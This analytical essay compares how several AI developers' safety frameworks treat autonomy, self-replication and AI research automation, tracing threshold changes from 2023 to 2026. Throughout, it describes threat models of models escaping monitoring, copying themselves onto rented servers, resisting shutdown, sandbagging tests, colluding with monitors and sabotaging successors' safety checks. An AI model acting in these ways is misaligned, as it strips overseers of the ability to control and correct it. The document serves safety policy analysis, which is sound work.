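A careful definition can avoid the overlap. For example, OpenAI's research category for autonomous replication covers only severe harm that a model could cause without using any capability from a tracked category.

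With separate categories, a developer can also miss a chain of events that runs through several of them. OpenAI describes one such chain in its cyber category. A model with both cyber skill and long-range autonomy might get past the company's closed test environments and monitoring, which could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and reduce "all other risks". A framework with separate categories can therefore cover such a chain, but only if the developer anticipates it.

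Treating autonomy as a factor in every domain doesn't solve this problem. The biology team could ask how autonomy helps with laboratory work and still overlook a break-in that disables the monitoring system it relies on. An assessor has to follow the chain of events from one domain into the next to find it. The objection therefore applies to both approaches whenever each team looks only at its own domain.

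### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has explicit criteria for deciding which capabilities to track. It gives a capability a Tracked Category, with its own tests and thresholds, if the capability creates a risk that meets all five:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal path by which the capability leads to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
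- **Severe:** the harm could be large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.
- **Net new:** existing tools, such as those available in 2021, could not produce the same outcome at that scale, at that cost or in the hands of that attacker.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

The three capabilities meet these criteria to different degrees:

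| | Offensive cyber skill | AI research automation | Agentic autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes | Yes, through the models it produces | Yes, mostly through other domains |
| Measurable | Yes | Partly | Tests track length of work better than harm |
| Severe | Possibly, though NotPetya fell far short | Indirectly | Mostly indirectly |
| Net new | Yes, in scale and cost | Yes | Yes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Often instantaneous | Potentially irremediable | Depends on the domain |

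OpenAI tracks cyber and self-improvement. It places long-range autonomy among its Research Categories, for which it develops threat models and tests but doesn't set High or Critical thresholds.

For cyber, severity is the hardest criterion to meet. The estimated damage from NotPetya was less than a tenth of the hundreds of billions of dollars that OpenAI requires. Karnofsky sets a lower bar of a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. He still thinks the case for cyber is probably weaker than for some of his other tripwires. He is unsure how much damage attacks would do, and evidence that a model is more skilled wouldn't fully settle that. OpenAI is more worried because it considers attacks on military and industrial systems, which could cause much larger losses than a ransomware attack.

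AI research automation meets the severity criterion only indirectly. OpenAI fears a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities that would be hard to track and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. Any deaths would be caused by the models that arrive sooner rather than by the acceleration itself. OpenAI also says that some Research Categories "do not cause direct risks themselves" and matter because they could undermine other safeguards. Self-improvement could arguably have been a Research Category too. When OpenAI split up its former autonomy category, it justified treating self-improvement separately partly on the grounds that self-improvement has its own tests. Those tests have limits because, as Karnofsky points out, some research tasks take months to show results.

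Measurability is therefore a large part of why self-improvement and autonomy are treated differently. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI describes its tracked categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", so a capability can lack a threshold because the tests are poor, even if the danger is large. This is one of Mowshowitz's main objections to the framework. OpenAI can reasonably answer that a threshold nobody can test for can't trigger anything. But if thresholds depend on good tests, the lack of one is weak evidence that a capability is safe.

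The last criterion can exclude dangers that build up slowly. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework because it didn't meet the criteria. Mowshowitz replied that people under the influence of a very persuasive model might not want to undo the harm, so a slow process could still become irreversible. Autonomy raises a similar problem. Meta describes how people could come to rely on AI systems for supervision, lose the skill to do it themselves and become unable to intervene effectively. This would happen gradually, and whether anyone could reverse it would depend on how early they tried.

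Karnofsky has two requirements that OpenAI's list lacks. The capability should be one that might emerge relatively soon, and its risk should be difficult to reduce. If an easy measure is enough, a developer can adopt it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, without needing a tripwire. By the same reasoning, if simple limits on what models may access will contain the risk from autonomy, the developer should impose them now. The case for an autonomy threshold is stronger if only burdensome measures would work, because the developer then needs to know when the risk justifies them.

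### If every other domain were blocked

Another test is whether the capability could still cause severe harm if perfect safeguards prevented all harm in every other domain. If it could, the developer needs some category that covers the remaining harm.

Offensive cyber skill passes this test. Even if nobody could use a model to make a weapon, and the model never escaped human control, a criminal could still use it to shut down hospitals or a power grid.

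Whether AI research automation should have its own threshold depends on which other domains are on the list. If the list includes biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, most of the harm that people fear from faster AI research would fall into one of those domains. A possible exception is Karnofsky's concern that a country or company a few months ahead could gain vastly more capable models and upset the balance of power. He calls this kind of risk speculative and highly debatable.

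If the list of risks omits loss of control, a separate threshold for the enabling capability has much more to cover. This may help explain why OpenAI handles the same capability differently in two documents. Its Preparedness Framework tracks self-improvement but has no category for loss of control, while its Frontier Governance Framework does the reverse. OpenAI could hold the same view of the danger in both documents and only classify it differently.

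Some researchers treat automated AI research as a danger that needs its own protections. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) proposes four minimum safeguards. The paper starts from a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. The red line limits what developers allow a model to do, so a developer could respect it even with a very capable model. This would avoid some of the difficulty of measuring capability, but the paper finds that the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear.

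Little of the risk from general autonomy remains once every other domain is blocked. One possible exception is autonomous replication. OpenAI defines it by almost exactly this test, counting only harm that doesn't depend on a tracked capability, and plans to respond by making replication a tracked category. Another possible exception is control of physical machines, such as Meta's example of a model that directs a swarm of commercial drones to injure people or destroy infrastructure after a person gives the initial order. A developer could cover both cases with narrow categories for replication and physical attacks, without a threshold for general autonomy.

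The test assumes that the other safeguards hold, but an enabling capability may break them. In OpenAI's example, a model with cyber skill and long-range autonomy gets past the monitoring that the other categories rely on. A capability that fails the test doesn't need its own harm domain, but it may still need a threshold at which the other teams must recheck their safeguards.

### Meta's outcome-led method

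Meta starts by listing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, then works back to capabilities. Its experts work out threat scenarios, or routes that could lead to each outcome, and identify what a model would have to be able or inclined to do for each scenario to succeed. They then test the model for those abilities and tendencies. Meta prefers this order because catastrophic outcomes change less over time than model capabilities. An outcome must meet four criteria that closely resemble OpenAI's. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it requires a scenario that its experts can simulate.

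In one of Meta's cyber scenarios, a model helps an attacker break into an organisation with security typical of its kind, at much lower cost. One ability that would enable this is "autonomous offensive operations", which means planning and completing an intrusion into a well-defended company network without setting off alarms. Autonomy is part of that ability and has no score of its own.

Meta tests the model in two stages, beginning with simple hacking puzzles. If the model has at least a 75% chance of solving the puzzles in any category when it gets ten attempts at each, Meta provisionally rates it as high risk and moves on to realistic networks. One sign of genuinely high risk is completing a difficult attack on a company-sized network without alerting standard defences.

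Meta rates a model as high risk if its release could "substantially contribute" to any threat scenario, meaning that the model would be a material factor in the outcome. Until April 2026, the model had to "uniquely enable" the scenario. The new wording suits enabling capabilities better, because they usually contribute to an attack in combination with other factors. Meta also relaxed the consequences of the rating. Previously, it was not to release a high-risk model and was to stop developing a critical one. Now it may proceed in both cases if it can show that safeguards reduce the risk to a moderate level. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta describes the new version as more rigorous, which is fair only for the criteria that trigger a high rating.

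The same update added loss of control to Meta's two original domains. For this domain, Meta departs from its usual method of listing the eventual catastrophes, because it thinks many of them can't be foreseen. It instead defines the outcomes as failures of control, in which Meta loses the ability to evaluate a model's safety before release or to monitor the model in use. It assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow.

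Meta includes automated AI research in this domain because it could lose the ability to evaluate models if new capabilities emerge faster than it can test for them. Meta first checks whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. If it can, Meta tests it on work typical of a senior research engineer. Meta also looks for signs that AI progress has sped up, such as models repeatedly reaching the top of new benchmarks in several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication.

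In practice, the two-hour check is a capability threshold, since a model that passes it must undergo further assessment. Meta therefore has a threshold for AI research automation even though it starts from outcomes. The main difference from OpenAI is that Meta places the threshold inside the loss-of-control domain, which ties the test to a particular failure, while OpenAI gives self-improvement its own category.

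Autonomy, by contrast, is spread across Meta's framework. It appears in the cyber scenarios as automated intrusion and money laundering, in a possible future domain for physical machines, and in early work on models that copy themselves. Meta also considers model autonomy and the theft of weights when deciding whether a model poses a critical chemical or biological risk. Each test then relates to a specific harm, which avoids a general autonomy threshold that every strong model crosses, but no single result measures a model's overall autonomy.

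Meta has applied the method to a model called Muse Spark and, in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, judged the residual risk acceptable in all three domains for use within its Meta AI product. This shows that a company can carry out an outcome-led assessment, but one favourable result can't show whether the method would catch a dangerous enabling capability. A model has to contribute substantially to at least one scenario to get a high rating, so a model that added a little risk to each of twenty scenarios could stay at moderate, even if the combined increase was large.

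## How have developers' frameworks treated autonomy?

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each began with a threshold for autonomy and later removed it or replaced it with something narrower. They moved parts of it into AI research automation and misalignment, and left the rest as a factor to consider in other domains. Microsoft has a separate category for autonomy.

Suppose a model can earn money online, use it to rent servers and run copies of itself on them. It is mediocre at AI research, poor at hacking and unskilled in biology, and it does not try to hide what it is doing. Whether it crosses a threshold depends on which developer's framework is applied and which year's version.

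### OpenAI's first version, December 2023

OpenAI (2023) tracked four categories in its first Preparedness Framework, a beta version: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". It included autonomy because an autonomous model would let people run large-scale misuse that adapts to its surroundings and evades attempts to shut it down, and because a model would need autonomy to copy itself out of a developer's systems, improve itself or acquire resources. Both reasons are about what autonomy makes possible, so OpenAI gave an enabling capability its own category from the start.

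| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Take single actions when told to | People can easily understand the outcome of each step |
| Medium | Chain together varied actions and acquire resources, for example by renting a cloud server, or do well-specified coding tasks on a small project | The model copes with some real-world errors |
| High | Do new, open-ended machine learning work in a company's own code that is a significant step towards self-improvement | AI research speeds up at once, though the gains may be limited |
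| Critical | Survive and replicate at a profit with minimal instructions, or copy itself out past current security, or do AI research fully autonomously | People would struggle to control the model, or its research could set off runaway improvement in AI |

OpenAI could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and could develop it further only if it was rated high or lower. The self-copying model would have been rated critical, so OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards lowered the rating.

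However, the scale measured different things at different levels. Medium was mostly about general tasks, while High was entirely about machine learning. A model that could run a small business for a month but couldn't do machine learning would have stayed at Medium until it could replicate or escape. Critical also grouped replication, escape and autonomous research, though a model might gain one without the others. A model that discovered how to train AI with half the computing power, which was OpenAI's example of autonomous research, might be unable to pay for a server.

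OpenAI acknowledged that its categories were partly a matter of convenience. It expected them to interact, and it had grouped some risks together to work efficiently and keep the list short. Separate categories still allowed specialists to design the tests and safeguards for each one, and a rise in risk in one category would trigger action even if the others hadn't changed.

### OpenAI's 2025 split

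In April 2025, OpenAI divided model autonomy into three parts. AI self-improvement became a tracked category with its own thresholds. Long-range Autonomy and Autonomous Replication and Adaptation became Research Categories, which OpenAI studies but doesn't use to decide whether it can release a model. OpenAI said the threat models for these two were not yet mature, but that both could become tracked categories later.

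OpenAI can make an ability a Research Category because it needs more research before it can measure the ability rigorously, or because the ability poses no direct risk but may threaten the safeguards that OpenAI relies on in its tracked categories. For example, if a model deceives its overseers, the deception may do no damage in itself, but it weakens the protection that a biology team gets from those overseers.

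For each Research Category, OpenAI undertakes to develop the threat model, work on better tests and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. Its Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can recommend changes to the framework. OpenAI also lists a potential response for each:

| Research Category | The ability | Potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carry out a High-level threat, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
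| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, gain resources and do severe harm through illegal activity | Turn it into a tracked category |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently in safety tests than in real use | Find a way to bring out the model's real ability, or assume a cautious upper estimate |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceive people, collude with monitoring models or sabotage protections | Require safeguards that withstand this, if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category |
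| Nuclear and Radiological | Help someone create a radiological threat, or develop or obtain a nuclear one | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

The last row shows that a risk in a Research Category is not necessarily small. OpenAI moved nuclear risk there partly because an attacker would face large physical obstacles, such as obtaining fissile material. But it also said that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. A risk's place on this list can therefore reflect how little OpenAI can learn about it, as well as how likely OpenAI thinks the harm is.

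#### The misalignment safeguards report

An ordinary OpenAI safeguards report lists the ways a planned release could lead to severe harm and matches each to a safeguard. It then gives evidence that the safeguards work and assesses the remaining risk. The misalignment report would do the same for harm that a model causes on its own.

Suppose a model is rated High in biology and can also order materials and direct a remote laboratory for weeks. The protections OpenAI already requires for biology guard against thieves and malicious customers. In the additional report, OpenAI would have to explain why the model won't make a pathogen that nobody asked for. It might show that the model has no permission to place orders, or that a monitoring system would catch it in time.

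This is a sensible way to treat a multiplier, because the extra work applies to models that combine autonomy with an already dangerous capability. But OpenAI calls it only a potential response, and says it will decide how autonomy should affect release as the category matures.

This plan is also in tension with the rest of the framework. OpenAI would use its long-range autonomy test results to argue that a misaligned model is safe because it can't act autonomously. But autonomy is on the research list, which covers abilities OpenAI is still working out how to measure. If the tests can't reliably detect autonomy, a low score doesn't reliably show that a model lacks it. Until the tests improve, OpenAI would do better to rely on restricted permissions and oversight.

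#### The replication clause

OpenAI's replication category is narrow, covering only severe harm done "without also utilizing capabilities tracked in other Tracked Categories". If copies of the self-copying model pay for their servers through thousands of small frauds, they meet the definition only when the damage reaches OpenAI's threshold for severe harm. If they break into other people's servers instead, the harm belongs to the cyber category because they are using a cyber capability.

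The clause could also create a gap. If the copies spread using hacking that is too simple to reach the High level for cyber, the clause would still exclude them from the replication category because they used hacking. Neither category would then require anything of OpenAI, although replication might make simple hacking much more damaging than it would be if one person did it.

The bar is also far higher than in 2023, when a model only had to replicate at a profit to be Critical, even if it harmed no one. Under the 2025 version, the self-copying model crosses no tracked threshold.

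Zvi Mowshowitz's objection that OpenAI should track autonomy despite its immature threat models is strongest for replication, because OpenAI had written a threshold for it in 2023, however rough, and withdrew that threshold instead of refining it. OpenAI can fairly say that it doesn't know what to measure for long-range autonomy in general.

### OpenAI's safeguards by stage, 2026

OpenAI decided to rewrite its Preparedness Framework in 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds in a document that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI was still using the existing version in September.

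*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes OpenAI's November account of its safeguards by stage. Much of that account concerns models acting without supervision, and the protections apply even before a model reaches an autonomy threshold.

During research, OpenAI doesn't yet trust a model's alignment to prevent harm. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, inside several layers of isolation, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It monitors everything these models produce and can stop their output within 35 seconds of an order. The stop is built into the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to add an off switch to an experiment.

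Two of OpenAI's reasons for these controls are about autonomy. During training, models take huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews one by one. Researchers also use larger groups of models than the public does, in one case setting 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem.

According to OpenAI, the danger changes significantly when employees start using the model in their ordinary work, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Isolation can no longer provide most of the protection, so the company relies more on alignment, filters and monitoring. Before this stage, it tests whether the model tends to bypass restrictions, partly by replaying records of earlier coding sessions.

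Protections that apply to every advanced model avoid the difficulty of measuring autonomy, but they use a lot of computing power. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. They also set no threshold at which OpenAI must do more. If next year's models can work alone for ten times as long, someone at the company has to notice that 35 seconds, or the present level of isolation, is no longer good enough.

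### How Google DeepMind dropped its autonomy domain

Google DeepMind (2024) announced its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024, with autonomy as one of four domains, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. Version 1.0 set a single autonomy threshold, which a model would reach if it could acquire resources by itself and use them "to run and sustain additional copies of itself on hardware it rents".

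That describes the self-copying model almost exactly. Google DeepMind worried that such a model could adapt to many kinds of harmful activity and expand without running short of resources. It expected the resulting risks to be large and hard to predict, and thought the activity could be especially hard to contain if well-equipped criminals supported it.

The company defined the domain as misuse, in which a person directs the model. It said only that a later version might cover misaligned AI. The first version therefore covered a criminal who sets a model to copy itself, but not a model that copies itself without being told to.

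From the beginning, Google DeepMind also treated autonomy as a factor in other domains. Version 1.0 of its framework lists agency, tool use and scientific understanding as "cross-cutting capabilities" that assessors would have to evaluate in every domain. Agency here means much the same as agentic autonomy. Every later version has a similar sentence that adds reasoning to the list, but the separate autonomy domain lasted less than nine months.

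#### The footnote of February 2025

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) removed autonomy, one of the framework's four original domains, on 4 February 2025. The explanation is in a footnote to the table of misuse thresholds. The accompanying announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), listed three key updates (on security, release procedures and deceptive alignment) and did not mention the removal.

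The footnote gives two reasons. First, a new section on misalignment covers most of the advanced risk that the autonomy threshold was meant to catch. Second, Google DeepMind's threat models for misuse suggested that an autonomous model needed no heightened protections at release and only fairly modest security for its weights.

The point about security also applies to the biological and cyber domains, which stayed. Google DeepMind recommended the same security level for models that reached those domains' thresholds, the second of five on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND. So the case for removing autonomy depends on the judgement that it needs no special protections at release. This could be right if criminals would mostly use an autonomous model for attacks that the biological and cyber safeguards already cover. It is less convincing for crimes such as very large-scale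 fraud, which belongs to neither domain. The footnote doesn't describe the threat models, so outsiders can't tell whether Google DeepMind considered such cases.

The new misalignment section had two levels, both based on what Google DeepMind calls instrumental reasoning. A model reaches the first level if it has enough situational awareness and stealth that the company can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Situational awareness means working out where and how it is running and using that knowledge, while stealth means getting around basic oversight. The planned response was an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. A model reaches the second level when such monitoring is no longer enough, and Google DeepMind left the response to that level to future research.

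These levels measure a different ability from the 2024 threshold they replaced. The self-copying model hides nothing, so it would have crossed the 2024 threshold but neither of the new ones. A model that was good at concealing its plans but couldn't earn enough to pay for a server would cross both new thresholds but not the old one. Stealth may well be the more important warning sign, since people can usually stop a model they can see misbehaving. But once copies are running on rented machines around the world, people may not be able to stop them even if they can see them.

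#### Versions 3.0 and 3.1

In September 2025, version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* moved AI research from the misuse section to a section of its own. The company explained that automating AI research could reduce society's capacity to manage AI risks and act as a "substantial cross-cutting risk factor" for other routes to severe harm. It thus described this ability as a multiplier but kept separate thresholds for it.

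Version 3.0 also removed the word "autonomy" from the names of the thresholds. Version 2.0 had a "cyber autonomy" level, for automated attacks on poorly defended organisations, and an autonomy level for AI research. Version 3.0 dropped the cyber autonomy level and changed "autonomy" to "automation" in the name of the AI research level.

Meanwhile, the misalignment section, which was supposed to have taken over most of the autonomy risk, became weaker. Google DeepMind described its levels as illustrative and recommended no security measures for them. For almost seven months, the section also had no explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable.

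Version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, merged misalignment with AI research and turned the first reasoning level into a tracked capability level, which marks a risk of significant but not severe harm. When a model reaches this level, Google DeepMind periodically assesses the model's tendencies, its abilities and the company's defences against it. These assessments cover risky uses inside Google, such as having a model build security systems or automate AI research. If too much risk remains, the company adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning.

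Google DeepMind can also accept the risk if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. That may be reasonable, but it relies heavily on behavioral tests, and the threshold is meant for models that might be able to evade oversight.

The thresholds for AI research have replaced the second reasoning level as the point at which harm from misalignment may become severe. A model that is poor at AI research would therefore stay in the lower tier however capable it was in other ways, including at deceiving people. This makes sense if the worst outcomes all involve AI that improves AI, but less sense if a deceptive model could do great damage in other ways, such as by sabotaging the software it writes.

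In version 3.1, agency helps determine which models the framework covers, because the definition of a frontier model refers to agentic abilities that approach or exceed those of Google's other models. Assessors must also consider agency in every domain. But it triggers a safeguard only if it helps push the model over some other threshold, and the self-copying model still doesn't cross one.

An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the new version an improvement, particularly the tracked levels. Its main criticism is that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders. This is a bigger problem for a cross-cutting capability than for one with its own threshold. A company can publish that a model has crossed a threshold, but only the people who estimated the model's biological risk may be able to see how much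 agency added to the estimate.

### Anthropic and Microsoft

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, also treated self-replication as a threshold. A model that showed early signs of being able to replicate itself would have needed the stronger protections of the company's third safety level, even if it could not help anyone make weapons.

In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a checkpoint, which a model would reach when it could do a wide range of software tasks that take a skilled person two to eight hours. Reaching the checkpoint would lead to further assessment and faster preparation, but wouldn't automatically require stronger protections. Anthropic created a separate threshold for those, based on AI research. Meta later used a two-hour software check in a similar way to Anthropic's checkpoint.

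By the time of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic was treating much of the remaining risk as a matter of misalignment and covert capabilities. Like Google DeepMind, it had moved from asking whether a model could support itself in the outside world to asking whether a model could act against its developer unnoticed.

Microsoft still had its advanced autonomy category in December 2025, when METR published its comparison in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A persistent model that hides nothing could cross Microsoft's threshold of several days' work without reaching Google DeepMind's level for stealth. The self-copying model might cross Microsoft's threshold too, since running a business that pays for its own servers probably takes that kind of persistence.

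### The changes by date

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had a threshold that a model could cross by replicating itself, and all three dropped it between October 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave reasons that don't support each other. OpenAI said it didn't understand the threat well enough to track it, while Google DeepMind was confident enough about misuse to say that no special protection was necessary at release. OpenAI's reason should stop applying as its threat models improve, and Google DeepMind's depends on how much of the old risk its misalignment section covers.

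| Date | Developer | Treatment of autonomy | What follows when a model reaches the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Threshold for early signs of self-replication | Stronger protections |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Tracked category with four levels, including AI research and replication | No release above medium, no further development above high |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | Misuse domain with a threshold for self-sustaining copies; agency also cross-cutting | A response plan for security and release |
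| October 2024 | Anthropic | Checkpoint based on software tasks of two to eight hours | Further assessment and preparation |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind | No autonomy domain; levels for stealth and situational awareness | Automated monitoring at the first level |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy and replication become Research Categories | For the Research Categories, potential responses only |
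| September 2025 | Google DeepMind | Misalignment levels illustrative; AI research in its own section | For misalignment, no explicit criteria |
| December 2025 (METR's survey) | Microsoft | Separate category, based on several days of general work | A "High" rating |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind | Misalignment merged with AI research; agency cross-cutting | Periodic assessment of misalignment risk, with added safeguards if needed |
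| August 2026 | Anthropic | Part of the case about misaligned models in high-stakes settings | An overall judgement of risk |
| August to November 2026 | OpenAI | Rewrite of the framework announced; safeguards described by stage | Isolation and monitoring without an autonomy threshold |

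## Is AI research automation a harm, a warning sign or a multiplier?

AI research automation is mainly a multiplier. Faster research doesn't hurt anyone directly, but it makes dangerous abilities arrive sooner in every domain. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all kept a threshold for it after they dropped their thresholds for replication. Such a threshold is most useful as a warning that safety plans made at the old pace are out of date. Automation could also lead to loss of control, depending on who checks the work as well as how fast it goes.

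### How faster research raises risk in other domains

Suppose a developer expects its models to become dangerous in biology in 12 months, in cyber in 18 months, and at evading oversight in 24 months. Three teams are building safeguards, and at the current pace all of them will finish in time. Then AI doubles the speed of the developer's research. With invented numbers, in months:

| | Biology | Cyber | Evading oversight |
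|---|---|---|---|
| Time until danger, old pace | 12 | 18 | 24 |
| Time until danger, double pace | 6 | 9 | 12 |
| Time needed for safeguards | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Time to spare, old pace | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| Time to spare, double pace | −2 | 3 | −3 |

The biology team will now finish two months late and the oversight team three months late, while the cyber team will still finish three months early. The models are no more dangerous than the developer expected, but they will be ready before two of the three safeguards. The developer can hold the models back until all the safeguards are ready, and the speedup then costs it some sales but adds little risk. If it releases them on schedule, people are exposed until the late safeguards are finished.

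AI could also help to build the safeguards. If it halved the time needed for all three, every team would again finish early, with half its original margin. So a lot depends on whether protective work speeds up as much as capability research. Some of it probably can, since a model can write a filter and test it overnight. But laboratory studies still have to wait for cells to grow, and hospitals and parliaments won't prepare twice as fast just because an AI company is working twice as fast.

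Computing power is only a rough measure of how much effort goes into safety. In one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D to safety work, according to *AI's role in building AI surging?* in the Indian business newspaper Mint. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic cautioned that safety research often needs less computing power than training does, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A low share therefore doesn't prove neglect, and one week of data can't show whether safety work is keeping up.

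Faster research also makes testing at fixed time intervals less reliable. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data and better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. The effective compute measure accounts for faster improvement in algorithms, but if three months now bring as much progress as six used to, a model tested on a calendar schedule could become dangerous between tests. Under its 2026 framework, Google DeepMind may test more often or lower its alert thresholds if faster progress has made its safety margin too small.

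### When faster research becomes loss of control

Anthropic has described three possible futures, according to The Decoder, a technology news site. In the first, progress stalls. In the second, people still choose the direction of research, but a company of 100 can do the work of 10,000 or more. In the third, AI systems improve themselves without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Anthropic places itself in the second.

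On that path, research automation is only a multiplier. Anthropic warns of authoritarian surveillance and tailored manipulation campaigns, which are harms caused by people who use AI for their own ends and remain in control of it. Loss of control is mainly a risk in the third future, and even there automation alone isn't enough to cause it, because an AI system might build exactly the successor its developers wanted.

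A misaligned model that automates AI research could sabotage the safety tests on its successor or train its own aims into it. It's also possible that nobody will understand the new system well enough to correct it. In a November 2026 proposal, covered in Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI warned that a system far beyond human understanding could be difficult to control even if its developers had designed it to follow human intentions. Automation makes this more likely, because researchers learn a lot about a system by building it, and under full automation they wouldn't be building it.

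The pressure for speed also gives companies a reason to cut human checks. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, the part of a job that nobody speeds up limits how fast the whole job can go. If AI makes 90% of research ten times as fast and people do the other 10% at their old speed, the whole process becomes about 5.3 times as fast. Even if the AI part took no time, the process could be at most ten times as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review is the new bottleneck at Anthropic. A company could remove that bottleneck by dropping the review, but it would lose a chance to notice mistakes and sabotage.

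Anthropic already relies heavily on automated systems to monitor its AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. The low rate of blocked actions may mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses problems, and we can't tell which from the rate alone.

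The fear of a sudden loss of control also rests on feedback, in which better models speed up the research that produces still better models. Suppose one generation takes 12 months to develop and each generation halves the time needed for the next. The total, 12 + 6 + 3 + … months, always stays below 24, so in theory any number of generations would fit into two years. If AI instead doubled the speed of research once and permanently, each generation would take six months and the tenth would arrive after five years. Real research would run into limits, such as the number of chips available for experiments, but nobody knows how soon. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that an extreme "intelligence explosion" may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

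### The thresholds side by side

| Developer and level | When a model or company reaches it | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High (2025) | The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer, compared with 2024 | Security controls at OpenAI's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical (2025) | The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security |
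| Google DeepMind, level 1 (version 1.0, 2024) | The model could significantly speed up research at a leading lab, for instance by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress | A response plan, with a pause or extra checks if protections aren't ready |
| Google DeepMind, level 2 (version 1.0, 2024) | The model could fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour | The same |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 (version 3.1, 2026) | People have used the model to speed up AI development, and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past | Security level 3, and a review with a safety case before outside release or high-risk internal use |
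| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 (version 3.1, 2026) | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost | Security level 4, recommended for the whole field, and the same review |
| Anthropic (July 2026) | AI capabilities improve, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Anthropic's own plans, plus recommendations for the industry that it doesn't commit to following alone |

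Amazon also gives automated AI research its own category. The wording of Anthropic's threshold comes from *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) by Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR.

The thresholds measure different things. OpenAI's High level concerns how much help each researcher gets, which could be large without speeding up the company much, for example if everyone's experiments are waiting for the same chips. Google DeepMind's automation level concerns whether a model can replace a team. DeepMind's acceleration level, Anthropic's threshold and the second test for OpenAI's Critical level all concern the actual speed of progress, which a developer can measure only after enough progress has happened. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by also counting a speedup that it expects.

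Google DeepMind's first level used to give more warning. In 2024, a model reached it if the model *could* speed up research when a lab deployed it widely. Under the 2026 version, somebody must already have used the model to do so, so a very capable model that Google had finished but not yet put to work could cross only the old level. Google DeepMind also replaced its example of a threefold speedup with the word "substantially", which leaves more to the company's judgement. However, it relaxed the cost requirement for full automation, so a model that costs as much as the people it replaces can now reach that level.

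OpenAI and Anthropic also set their thresholds at very different speeds. OpenAI illustrates its Critical level with a generation completed in four weeks, which implies that one took about 20 weeks in 2024. At twice the 2024 pace, a generation would take about ten weeks. A company moving at that speed might meet Anthropic's threshold, but under OpenAI's speed test it would still be far from the point where development has to stop.

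*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on an online forum, argues that about three years of progress could build up before the speed test was met. The arithmetic is plausible, since seven months at five times the old pace amount to 35 months of progress. The post also points out that OpenAI hasn't defined a generational improvement or said how many months "several" means. Without those definitions, two honest assessors could disagree about whether the same data required the company to stop.

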